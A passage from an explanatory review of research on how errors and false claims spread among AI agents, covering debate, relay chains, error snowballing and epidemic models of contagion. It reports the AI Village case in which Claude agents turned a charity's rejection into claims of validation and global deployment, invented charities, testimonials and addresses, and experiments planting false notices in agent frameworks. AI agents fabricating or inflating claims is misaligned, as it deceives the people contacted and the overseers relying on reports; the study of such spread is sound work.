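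Training can also make a model too resistant to its peers. When Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only on examples of resisting false group memories, the scripted groups overturned 18.2% of its correct answers instead of 99.5%. But the model also gave up 38.5% of its correct answers when its peers endorsed them. Adding examples in which peers were right reduced this to 1.1%, while the share overturned by scripted groups rose only to 21.5%.

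The trade-off is strict only for an agent that can't tell good sources from bad. Mythos 5 did well in both of Anthropic's experiments, so a model can get better at resisting lies without starting to ignore a lone witness. Anthropic points out that human institutions also make trust conditional: people who lie risk their reputations, and courts give less weight to interested parties while protecting a single witness. Agents mostly lack equivalent safeguards.

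A warning about a particular source can also help without making an agent distrust everyone. Becker and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, warning that the extra information supplied with the question might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points when the agents voted and up to 28 when the last speaker decided. It didn't significantly change accuracy when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, perhaps because the others had already committed to their answers.

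### When discussion corrects errors

Researchers first had models debate hoping to make them more accurate, and some early results were encouraging. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), ten GPT-3.5 agents played people with different backgrounds and opinions. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and gave its opinion, which the researchers scored from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The 15 topics all had settled answers, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. The average opinion started at 0 and ended at −1.33 for false claims and 0.52 for true ones. The groups moved towards the truth, although the larger shift on false claims may partly reflect a general readiness to disagree. When the researchers told agents to dismiss anything that contradicted their beliefs, opinions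 stayed divided.

GPT-3.5 had already learned that global warming is real, so the discussion probably let the agents drop their assigned roles rather than discover the truth. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) lends this some support. In some model families, the weight that agents gave to the correct answer moved outside the range of the group's starting opinions, which can't happen if agents only average one another's views. Something in the model itself was influencing them, and that influence helps only with facts the model has already learned.

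On ordinary questions, copies of one model seem to gain little from debate beyond what a vote would give them. *Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a theoretical reason. If p_t is an agent's belief in the correct answer after round t, and agents update on one another's answers by Bayes' rule in the way the paper assumes, then

E[p_{t+1} | p_t] = p_t

The expected belief after the next round of debate equals the current belief. Some debates correct an error and others introduce one, and these cancel out on average, so most of the benefit comes from taking a majority vote. This result depends on the assumed updating rule, but it fits Becker and colleagues' finding that debate and independent voting were statistically indistinguishable in 16 of 18 comparisons when no agent was misinformed.

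Different models can gain more from talking to each other than copies of one model do. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a chat and asked them to reach agreement. The models estimated the number of disks in a jar, judged research papers, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work and forecast football matches. In all four tasks, the agreed answer was more accurate than the average of the three models' initial answers. On the jar task, discussion also led to more accurate answers than showing each model the others' estimates. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion on either of the two tasks where the researchers tested them.

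The experiment shows that different models can correct one another's ordinary misjudgements, but it included no planted falsehoods, so it does not show that they can resist a persuasive error. In three of the four tasks, one model's own answers were more accurate than the group's. The more accurate model was Google's for the jars and the football and Anthropic's for the research papers, so nobody could have known in advance which one to trust.

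## How errors change as work passes from agent to agent

In a discussion, the agents all answer the same question, so an error keeps much the same form as it spreads. In a chain, each agent makes something new from the previous agent's output, so an error can change form. On the grant team, for example, an agent that has accepted the wrong deadline of 14 March might tell the applicants they have plenty of time. The message is wrong because the date is wrong, but it contains no date for anyone to check. The agent could instead have corrected the date, marked it as doubtful or left it out.

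### How a rejection became a global rollout

In a well-documented case from the AI Village, a claim grew at almost every step. The agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the Village's Claude models emailed charities to promote it. Tekofsky reports that only Heifer International answered. Two of its representatives turned the tool down in separate replies, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

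Opus 4.1 read the reply from the charity Heifer correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach" and must therefore have reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and called this "social proof".

Over dozens of emails, the agents turned this into much larger claims. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and credited the charity with a loading-speed test that another Village agent, o3, had done. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and made up one or two other charities that were starting to use it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes. Opus 4.1 first combined its own rejection with Sonnet 4.5's "social proof", and eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated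 and deploying globally".

Opus 4.1's memory held both the refusal and the claimed endorsement the whole time, but the agent evidently did not check the false claim against the true record. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' written reasoning and suggests "doublethink", meaning that the agent held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

The agents also exaggerated in a second email campaign, for a daily puzzle game, where they had no false claim from a teammate to build on. Most of them were accurate for about the first five to ten emails, then began making false claims. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the game, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and player numbers. Sonnet 4.5's misreading therefore probably explains why the charity emails cited Heifer, but not why the claims kept growing.

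The agents tried to send about 300 emails in the two campaigns, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Tekofsky's account relies on selected examples, so it can't show how often errors grow this way. It also didn't happen with every agent, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven emails were truthful.

### What relaying does without a motive to persuade

The Village agents were trying to persuade charities. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied relaying without such a goal. They passed a 195-word news article through a chain of 100 fresh copies of Gemini 3 Flash, telling each copy only to share the important parts with the next. They ran the chain 100 times.

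On average, 8.8 of the 26 tracked details survived, and most losses came in the first 20 steps. The town's name survived in every chain, but half of the hedged statements were gone after one step. The article shrank to about 50 words, so the model mostly deleted details rather than inventing replacements.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, written with different degrees of certainty. On a scale from 0 (very tentative) to 10 (absolutely certain), the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. Relaying alone would therefore tend to turn a guess into a moderately confident statement, but not into a claim of worldwide adoption. This suggests that the Village agents exaggerated because they wanted to persuade, although they also ran on different models.

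The way agents hand over work may be part of the reason doubt gets lost. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may be weighing several possibilities when the next agent needs a single answer, search query or completed form field. The first agent has to choose one, and it passes on that choice without its doubts.

### A four-state model of a wrong figure

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, modelled how an error becomes harder to find as agents rework it. In its chain of agents, a researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into a report, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each agent after the researcher saw only the previous agent's text.

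In their example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3%, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure was right, costs had fallen by about 4%, so the writer explained an increase that hadn't happened.

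The model gives the error four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. It is a Markov model, so the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current state. The escape probability is the chance that an error gets past the check at a handover. To estimate it, Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures across 140 financial questions and had a program compare the numbers with reference values at each handover. The escape probability was 24.6% between the researcher and the analyst, 48.3% between the analyst and the writer, and 89.3% between the writer and the reviewer.

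Multiplying these gives the model's prediction for passing all three checks:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%

The product is correct only if each number is the chance that an error passes a check given that it passed the earlier ones, and the reported results show that this isn't the case. The three checks together caught 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% passed them all, more than twice the prediction. The check after the researcher caught 75.4% by itself, so the other two added only 1.5 percentage points. About 94% of the errors that passed the first check also passed the other two, whereas the product implies 43%.

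One likely reason is that the same feature of an error can make every check miss it. Singh and Pawar mention format changes, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", which their program could fail to match. *Maat* (2026) similarly objects to multiplying success rates along a chain, because agents reuse earlier work and their failures aren't independent.

The 89.3% also overstates how hard errors in the narrative were to catch, because it counts every planted figure that the last check didn't flag, including those no longer in the text. Only 24.6% of the planted figures were still in the writer's text, and the check flagged 10.7% of the original total, or roughly 43% of the figures it could have found. The same calculation gives about 78% for the check after the researcher and 74% for the one after the analyst. Errors did become harder to catch, but much less steeply than the escape probabilities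 suggest.

A separate experiment without checks between the agents gave a similar result. GPT-4o, judging the text without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the reviewer's. Detection fell most when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations and changed little at the reviewer's step.

### Chains in which errors weaken

*Hallucination Cascade* found that unsupported claims became less common along a chain of agents. Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. The agents wrote about ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers.

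To score an answer, Jamshidi and colleagues split it into short factual claims and gave each a score from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported). The scores combined a comparison with reference facts and the judgement of a language model. The comparison counted for more when an answer's claims closely matched the reference facts. In simplified form, the hallucination score H of an answer with n claims is their average:

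H = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The amplification factor is the last agent's score divided by the first agent's, so a value below 1 means that the score fell. It was about 0.64 (0.272/0.422) in the three-agent chains and about 0.84 in the two-agent chains.

H, the average across an answer's claims, can fall without any agent correcting a claim. Suppose an answer has ten claims, four completely unsupported and six fully supported, so H is 0.4. If the next agent deletes two of the unsupported claims, H falls to 2/8, or 0.25. To see how much of the fall in H came from correction, Jamshidi and colleagues matched each claim to the most similar one in the next answer.

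| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| Hallucination kept | 24.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Hallucination weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Hallucination amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| Factual claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
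| Turned into a different claim | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The agents most often corrected errors and seldom amplified them, but they also damaged or removed some correct material. Factual accuracy, meaning agreement with the reference facts, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains and from 0.795 to 0.790 in the two-agent chains.

Part of this pattern comes from the order of the models. GPT-5.3's average hallucination score equals the average for first agents, and Llama's equals the average for third agents, so the models evidently kept fixed positions in the main runs. A fall along the chain could therefore simply reflect a difference between GPT-5.3 and Llama.

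Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders of the three models, so GPT-5.3's results can be compared across positions. Its score averaged 0.418 when it went first and was 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last. This drop is a little over half the size of the one in the main three-agent runs, so working from earlier answers seems to have helped. Factual accuracy in the chains that ended with GPT-5.3 was 0.789 and 0.791, almost the same as when it went first. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from ending the chain with Llama.

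### Why the two results differ

Singh and Pawar tracked specific planted numbers, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over every claim in an answer, most of which were presumably not planted. The matching method Jamshidi and colleagues used counts a claim as deleted if the next answer contains nothing similar enough. If an analyst replaced a wrong cost with a wrong growth rate, the method could record a deletion even though the error had survived in another form.

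Singh and Pawar's method can also miss a transformed error. With no checks, 60.7% of their planted figures survived to the final report, but they appear to have searched only for the planted numbers. A report that dropped the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% rise could be counted as free of the error.

Later agents also had a better chance of detecting mistakes in some tasks than in others. A model has learned a lot about photosynthesis in training and may recognise a false statement about it. It is much less likely to have learned a company's costs in a particular year, and a plausible wrong figure looks no different from the right one. Singh and Pawar's later agents couldn't check the figures because they had neither the filings nor the researcher's original notes.

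*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such access matters by varying it while keeping the rest of the chain the same. Four agents in turn extracted the facts from an arithmetic word problem, set up the calculation, computed the result and formatted the answer. The researchers planted a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer in the first agent's output. They then divided the chain's accuracy with these errors by its accuracy without them to find the share it retained.

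When later agents saw only the previous agent's output, three of the four models retained 23–37% of their accuracy. When all the later agents could also see the original problem, the same models retained about 70%. The fault did not detectably reduce the accuracy of the fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, which did poorly even without it.

The gain came from the content of the problem, not from the longer prompt. When Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the problem with a blank, retention on the main model, Qwen3-14B, was only 22%. Showing agents all the earlier outputs did not make up for leaving out the problem, since those outputs included the planted fault. Most of the benefit came from showing the problem to the agent directly after the fault. This alone raised retention on Qwen3-14B from 37% to 76% and added about 60 tokens (word fragments) to a run of roughly 918.

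This is good evidence that access to the original task explains part of the difference between the two papers. The experiment tested small models, with their reasoning modes turned off, on problems that contain all the information needed to solve them. Jamshidi and colleagues gave their agents the original prompt but no reference document, so the agents must have relied more on what they had learned in training.

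An agent that has the evidence to answer correctly may still give a wrong answer after reading another agent's draft. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave one agent's draft to a second agent that had its own evidence, such as relevant passages or the layout of a database. In 2,667 cases, the second agent could answer correctly from the evidence alone. After it saw the draft, its answer became wrong in 297 of those cases (11.1%). The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and task. These rates include cases where the draft was correct, so they understate the risk from a wrong one.

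In 77 of 82 harmful changes that Gong and colleagues examined, the second agent had copied the draft's wrong answer. On a database task, GPT-4o-mini dropped 17 correct answers after seeing the draft but only 2 when it made the same number of attempts without it, so the extra attempt alone didn't explain the losses. Labelling the draft as unverified tool output made no detectable difference. Correct drafts helped, though, so withholding every draft would also remove useful corrections.

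Because agents respond so differently, Yu, Lu and colleagues predict a whole team's behaviour from measurements of each agent. In the simplest version of their model, with one type of error and one chain of agents, each handover passes on a fraction a of the previous agent's error, and the receiving agent multiplies it by m. The error therefore shrinks at each step if a × m is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The full model tracks four types of error, including factual errors and unfaithfulness to the source, and replaces a and m with tables of numbers so that one type of error in an agent's input can lead to another type in its output.

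Yu, Lu and colleagues estimated these numbers from paired runs with and without a planted error. They then used only the initial error and the team's layout to predict how much the final output would change in new runs. Across three Qwen models, the predicted and measured rankings of test conditions had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that predicted the final change directly. The method predicts only how much the text changes, so a team with a low predicted change could still get an important fact wrong.

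## Epidemic models of error spread

In a chain, each agent hands its work to one other agent. Many teams have more links, so an agent that has accepted a false claim can pass it to several teammates at once, and they can pass it on or send it back. One sick person can similarly infect several others, so researchers have borrowed equations from epidemiology to work out whether an error will spread through a group of agents or die out.

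### Infection as a model of adoption

The simplest epidemic models put everyone in one of two states. Susceptible people don't have the disease but could catch it, and infected people have it and can pass it on. *Large language models for spreading dynamics in complex systems* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes two classic models. In the SIS model (susceptible–infected–susceptible), people who recover can catch the disease again, as with the common cold. In the SIR model (susceptible–infected–recovered), people who recover become immune, as with smallpox.

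When these models are applied to agents, an agent is infected if it has adopted a particular false claim and susceptible if it hasn't. A contact happens when one agent reads another's output. β is the chance that a contact leads to adoption, and δ is the chance per round that an agent drops the claim. On the grant team, the planner becomes infected when it builds its schedule around the wrong deadline of 14 March, and it recovers if it goes back to the right date. The SIS model fits a planner that might accept 14 March again when the next message repeats it, while the SIR model fits one that has saved the funder's call and checks every later claim against it.

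### Several exposures in one round

Xie and colleagues built an SIS model in which sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the false claim in round t. When agent i reads agent j's output, the error spreads to i if j holds the claim, which has probability sⱼ(t), and i then accepts it, which has probability β. So j passes on the error with probability βsⱼ(t) and fails to with probability 1 − βsⱼ(t).

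Agent i may read several others. If each exposure is an independent attempt, the chance that they all fail is the product of the separate chances of failure. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

fᵢ(t) = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − βsⱼ(t))

where Π means multiplying over every agent j that i reads. With β at 0.37, one agent that certainly holds the error convinces a reader 37% of the time. Two such agents convince it 60% of the time, three 75% and five 90%, so each extra source adds less than the one before.

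The update equation combines new adoptions with recoveries:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))fᵢ(t)

The first term is the chance that the agent already held the error and kept it, and the second is the chance that it didn't hold the error and adopted it. Averaging sᵢ(t) over all agents gives the error coverage S(t).

### When a small error grows

At the start, few agents hold the error, and this allows two simplifications. Almost every agent is still susceptible, so 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1. Two exposures also rarely succeed in the same round, so the product formula gives nearly the same answer as adding up the separate chances. For example, two exposures that each have a 1% chance of success give 1.99% by the formula and 2% by addition. The update equation becomes

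sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ sⱼ(t)

where Σ means adding over every agent that i reads.

Growth now depends on β, δ and the pattern of links. The spectral radius, ρ, reduces that pattern to one number. It is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom, and it measures how fast the number of possible routes through the network multiplies with each extra step. In a fully connected group of six, each agent can pass a claim to five others, so the number of routes grows fivefold at every step and ρ is 5. In a ring where each agent reads both of its neighbours, ρ is 2. In a star, five workers exchange messages only with a central hub. The hub can pass a claim to five workers, but each worker can pass it only back to the hub, so the number of routes grows fivefold every two steps and ρ is √5, or about 2.2.

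If the network has loops that connect all its agents, the approximate equation eventually multiplies coverage by (1 − δ) + βρ in each round. This factor is greater than 1, and the error grows, when

βρ > δ

The error becomes more common when agents adopt it faster than they recover from it. The ratio βρ/δ serves as a reproduction number, the average number of further adoptions that one adoption causes.

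### Six agents, one of them wrong

For a fully connected group, Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025. Suppose these values hold for the grant team, all six agents read one another's output, and only the reader agent has adopted the date 14 March. Coverage then starts at 1/6, or 17%.

After one round, the reader still holds the error with probability 0.975, and each of the other five has adopted it with probability 0.37. The expected number of agents in error is 0.975 + 5 × 0.37 = 2.825, so coverage is 47%.

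In the second round, an agent that hasn't yet adopted the date reads the reader and four other teammates, any of whom may now repeat it. Its chance of adopting is

1 − (1 − 0.37 × 0.975)(1 − 0.37 × 0.37)⁴ ≈ 0.645

Each of the five therefore holds the error with probability 0.975 × 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.645 ≈ 0.767. The same calculation for the reader gives 0.964, and coverage reaches 80%. A third round raises coverage to about 95%.

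The growth condition holds by a wide margin, since βρ is 0.37 × 5 = 1.85 and δ is only 0.025. Better recovery alone can't reverse it, because δ is a probability and can't exceed 1. Even if every agent dropped the error one round after adopting it (δ = 1), coverage would still rise from 17% to 31% and settle at about 32%, because agents would keep catching the error from one another. To stop the growth, transmission would also have to fall, with β below 0.2 if δ were 1 and below 0.005 at the fitted recovery rate.

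This conclusion depends on when corrections arrive. In the model by Xie and colleagues, an agent that adopts an error always has a chance to pass it on before recovering. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) uses a continuous-time model in which a correction can come at any moment. Faster correction then gives an agent less time to spread the claim, so fast enough correction stops the growth. For the grant team, correcting the planner before it sends its next message would work much better than correcting it afterwards.

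The 80% figure is also an average, and individual runs would vary a lot. The chance that none of the five adopts the date in the first round is 0.63⁵, or about 10%. Chance also mattered a lot in Niu and colleagues' simulations of 32 simple agents, which used no language models. They counted an outbreak when at least seven agents had adopted the error. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with a reproduction number of 0.64, 19.6% at 1.2 and 58.4% at 2.4. So in a group of this size, a reproduction number of 1 doesn't sharply separate safe teams from unsafe ones, and even at 1.2 most runs didn't become outbreaks.

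### What happened in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested how far an error spreads in working software by putting their outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions in each of six popular frameworks. In five of them, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents had adopted it by the end.

The shape of the network affected the speed of spread more than the final coverage. LangChain and MetaGPT pass work along a chain, so coverage rose in steps. LangGraph and CrewAI have a manager that directs the workers, and coverage jumped once the manager adopted the notice. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all the agents read a shared conversation, and the error reached everyone within three steps. Some of the teams that reached 100% coverage included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent. A reviewer that sees only its teammates'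 work may have no reason to doubt a plausible notice.

In the two frameworks with a manager, the spread depended heavily on where the notice started. Xie and colleagues found that a notice planted in the manager, the hub of the star, reached all the agents. When they planted it in a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. They attribute the difference to position, since a worker's error can reach the other workers only if the manager adopts it first.

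Position alone can't explain such a large gap, at least in their model. They fitted a β of 0.67 to a star-shaped network. With that value and no recovery, the update equation predicts that an error starting with one worker in a team of four reaches about 70% coverage after two rounds and 88% after three, so starting at a worker should only delay the spread. A better explanation is that β differs by direction, because workers readily accept what the manager tells them but the manager accepts much less from them.

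Some of these errors may also never have started to spread. If the infection rate is the average share of agents infected, one infected worker in a team of four counts as 25%, so a rate of 9.7% means that in most runs even the worker with the planted notice didn't adopt it or never got a turn to speak.

One way to handle unequal links is to measure each one separately. *Contagion Networks* (2026) did this for the preferences that models show when they judge answers, which are not false claims but can spread in a similar way. For a group of three different models, the matrix of measured influences had a spectral radius of 1.296, which implies growth. No model's influence on another was above 0.163, so most of the spectral radius must come from each model's tendency to keep its own preference. In the notation used here, 1.296 corresponds to the whole growth factor, (1 − δ) + βρ, not to ρ alone.

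### How good are the fitted values?

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from a separate experiment, in which five agents passed on a random codeword for five rounds. They ran it 20 times for each network and chose the values that best reproduced the average coverage. The spectral radii below follow from the networks they describe.

| Network of five agents | Spectral radius ρ | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Final coverage |
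|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The model's curves match the observed ones closely, but this is limited evidence for the model because each fit adjusts two parameters to match only four points, and many other models could probably do as well. A codeword can't be wrong, so agents have no reason to reject it or drop it later. The near-zero recovery rates may therefore reflect how agents copy text more than how they treat false claims.

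Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs of runs in which they had inserted false instructions. The fitted recovery rates were again low, at 0.02 or less, but the fit was worse, with an average squared error of 0.029, or a typical miss of about 17 percentage points. CrewAI and LangGraph have the same star shape, yet the attack succeeded in 42% of runs in CrewAI and nearly all runs in LangGraph. The network diagram therefore leaves out something important about how each framework handles messages.

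The recovery rate, δ, is especially uncertain. For AutoGen without defences, one fit gave β = 0.363 and δ = 0.002, and another gave β = 0.26 and δ = 0.10. For four agents that all read one another, the reproduction number is about 545 with the first fit and about 8 with the second. Both are far above 1, so both fits predict growth, but neither number means much by itself. Xie and colleagues advise against using the ratio when δ is close to zero, and they describe their criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

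Independent evidence on recovery is mixed. When Yu, Wang and colleagues silenced the agent promoting a false claim, the others went on accepting it, which fits a very low recovery rate. In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents* (Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues, 2025), some agents that had accepted a rumour rejected it after reading other agents' posts. Recovery probably depends on whether an agent encounters a reason to reject the claim.

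### An error can cross a chain that the condition calls safe

The one-way chain shows a more basic limit of the growth condition. In Xie and colleagues' diagrams of the codeword experiment, each agent in a chain sends its output only to the next one. Every route ends at the last agent, so no route is longer than the chain and the spectral radius ρ is zero. The condition βρ > δ then can't hold, however high β is, yet coverage in the chain reached 92%.

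The mathematics is correct, but it describes the long run. In the model, an error in a one-way chain must eventually fade because it can't circulate, but it can reach every agent first. It also fades slowly. At the fitted recovery rate of 0.005, the first agent has an even chance of having dropped the error only after about 138 rounds, so a team that finishes its work in five rounds won't see the decline.

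The two frameworks that work as chains have the same problem. They pass work only forwards, so their spectral radius is zero, yet their final coverage was 89.2% and 100%. In the codeword experiment, Xie and colleagues also tested a chain with randomly chosen backward links. Adding such links cannot lower the spectral radius, but final coverage was lower, at 82%. For a short project, running the update equation round by round is better than relying on the growth condition.

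### Reproduction numbers in question answering

A constant β treats every claim and every sender alike. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, replaced it with a probability that depends on who is speaking and how. The chance that agent i adopts a claim from agent j is

Pᵢⱼ = σ(β₁c − β₂D + β₃S)

Here c is the sender's confidence in the claim, D is how much the two agents disagree, and S is the influence from their positions in the network. The weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ set how much each factor counts, and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability. A confident claim from a well-placed agent with similar views is most likely to spread.

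Jamshidi then calculated a reproduction number by adding up each agent's chances of adopting a claim from every other agent and averaging the totals over all N agents:

R = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ

In the experiments, six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. When the agents were under attack and had no defence, R was 0.86 in a ring, 1.13 in a fully connected group and 1.21 in a scale-free network, where a few agents have most of the links. R also rose from 0.89 with three agents to 1.31 with twelve, and from 0.78 after one round to 1.32 after ten.

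Without an attack, R was far below 1, although the paper gives it as 0.34 in one place and 0.04 in another. Taken at face value, this would mean spontaneous errors tend to die out and only a deliberate attack makes them self-sustaining.

The measured hallucination rates don't support such a clean division. In the ring under attack, R was below 1, so errors should have faded, but the hallucination rate was 18% higher in the last round than in the first. The same thing happened with three agents. New errors may have appeared faster than old ones died out. R doesn't measure this because it covers only the spread of existing claims. Jamshidi also lists an R of 0.34 for a single agent, which has no teammate to infect. The ordering of the networks is therefore more credible than the exact point at which R passes 1.

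Even the ordering should be treated with some caution. Jiang and colleagues explain that the epidemic threshold falls to zero in a very large scale-free network, because the hubs can keep even a weakly infectious disease circulating. A network of six agents is too small to test this.

### When the truth can spread too

In the models so far, only errors spread. In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) let agents persuade one another toward correct answers too. They ran 100 copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and gave each background text that was accurate, misleading or irrelevant. At each step, one agent read another's answer to a multiple-choice question and then gave its own, which could be "I don't know".

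A simplified version of their model has only two states, right and wrong. Let A be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in one step and B the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. The population stops changing when the flows in the two directions are equal, and the share of agents that are right is then

A / (A + B)

For instance, if A is 0.3 and B is 0.1, then 75% of the agents end up right. In the full model, A and B depend on how many of an agent's neighbours are right, so the final share also depends on the network.

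Jain and colleagues estimated the chances of switching from the first 150 interactions and used them to predict how the share of correct agents would change. The predicted and actual curves had an average correlation of 0.93 over ten runs. This is better evidence than a fit to a whole curve, because the estimate left out much of the curve. But the method requires known correct answers and data from the start of a run, so it can forecast how a population that is already running will change, but a designer can't use it to judge in advance whether a new team will be safe.

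In a second set of experiments, 100 copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about books, news events and recently changed facts. Only 35% were guaranteed a text with the correct answer. When they could send one another messages of up to 100 tokens, 54–70% ended up with the correct answer, depending on the type of question. Some would have been right without help, so these figures don't measure how far correct answers spread. Comparing which agents received the text is more informative. Giving it to the most influential agents raised the final share of correct agents, while giving it to agents with little influence made almost no difference, so the hub of a network can spread corrections as well as errors.

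### Do more links mean more errors?

In the growth condition, adding a link can only increase ρ, and so the risk of spread, if β stays the same when an agent gains readers. Niu and colleagues also analysed the case where each agent divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers. If all readers are equally susceptible, the reproduction number is then the same for every network in which each agent has at least one reader, because extra links give the error more routes but weaken each one by the same proportion.

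In one experiment, six copies of Grok 4.3 received a set of 36 fictional tasks, each with two possible answers, and one copy started with the wrong answer. On average, 0.667 agents adopted that answer when two read it, 1.333 when four did, and 1.667 when five did. In each case, that was one third of the readers, so adding readers did not make each one less likely to adopt the error. This makes sense because each reader receives a complete copy of the message.

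On average, the error didn't spread to most agents, even where one agent caused 1.667 adoptions on average. Niu and colleagues ran the discussion to its end on 12 of the tasks. The share of the other five agents that finished with the wrong answer was 20% when each agent had two neighbours and 33% when each had four or five. This may be because an error in a group of six soon runs out of new agents to reach. Another possibility is that every reader adopted the error on the same third of the tasks and none did on the rest, which would also produce exactly one third in every network. Adoption would then depend mostly on the claim itself and very little on chance.

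In larger simulations of human social networks, rumours have spread less in denser networks. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini agents play people with different personalities and post messages to their friends. In a network of 100 agents averaging four friends each, a rumour reached up to half of them. It spread less in networks where agents had about eight friends, and less still in a 168-agent network copied from Facebook, where they had about 20. Hu and colleagues suggest that agents with more friends saw a wider range of posts, which made any one rumour less persuasive.

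The networks also differed in how tightly friends clustered together, so the number of links may not be the only cause. Agents dismissed most rumours about history or engineering, such as a claim that the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu is still alive. Hu and colleagues attribute this to what the model learned in training. An agent can't learn a funder's deadline from training, so a plausible wrong date might behave more like the errors in the Grok experiment.

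### Exposures are not independent

The product formula assumes that each message is an independent attempt to persuade, but the fitted values suggest otherwise. In the chain, where each agent reads only one other, a single exposure succeeded 92% of the time. In the fully connected group, four exposures succeeded 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%, of the time. If β described how easily an agent accepts a claim, and the exposures were independent, four should almost always have succeeded. The fitted β seems to include some of the network effect that ρ should have captured.

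Extra exposures can add little, partly because messages in a team often share an origin. If the planner and the budget agent both took the date 14 March from the reader, hearing it from both is hardly better evidence than hearing it from one. Later exposures can also add more than the first, as in the S-shaped curves that Banerjee and Moghaddas measured. The product formula can't reproduce that pattern for any value of β.

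## Peer reinforcement, tipping points and lock-in

Researchers who study human networks distinguish simple contagion from complex contagion. In simple contagion, one exposure can be enough, as when someone catches a cold from one sick person. In complex contagion, people usually need to hear from several others, as when they wait to join a protest until several friends are going. The S-shaped curves suggest that beliefs can spread among agents by complex contagion.

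Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, express the difference between simple and complex contagion with two probabilities. Each exposure leads a person to adopt with probability p₁ until they have met a set number of different adopters, and with probability p₂ from then on. The contagion is simple if p₁ and p₂ are equal and complex if p₂ is higher. Extra exposures help in both cases because each is another chance to adopt, but in a complex contagion the later exposures are also more persuasive.

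### A ring of thirty agents

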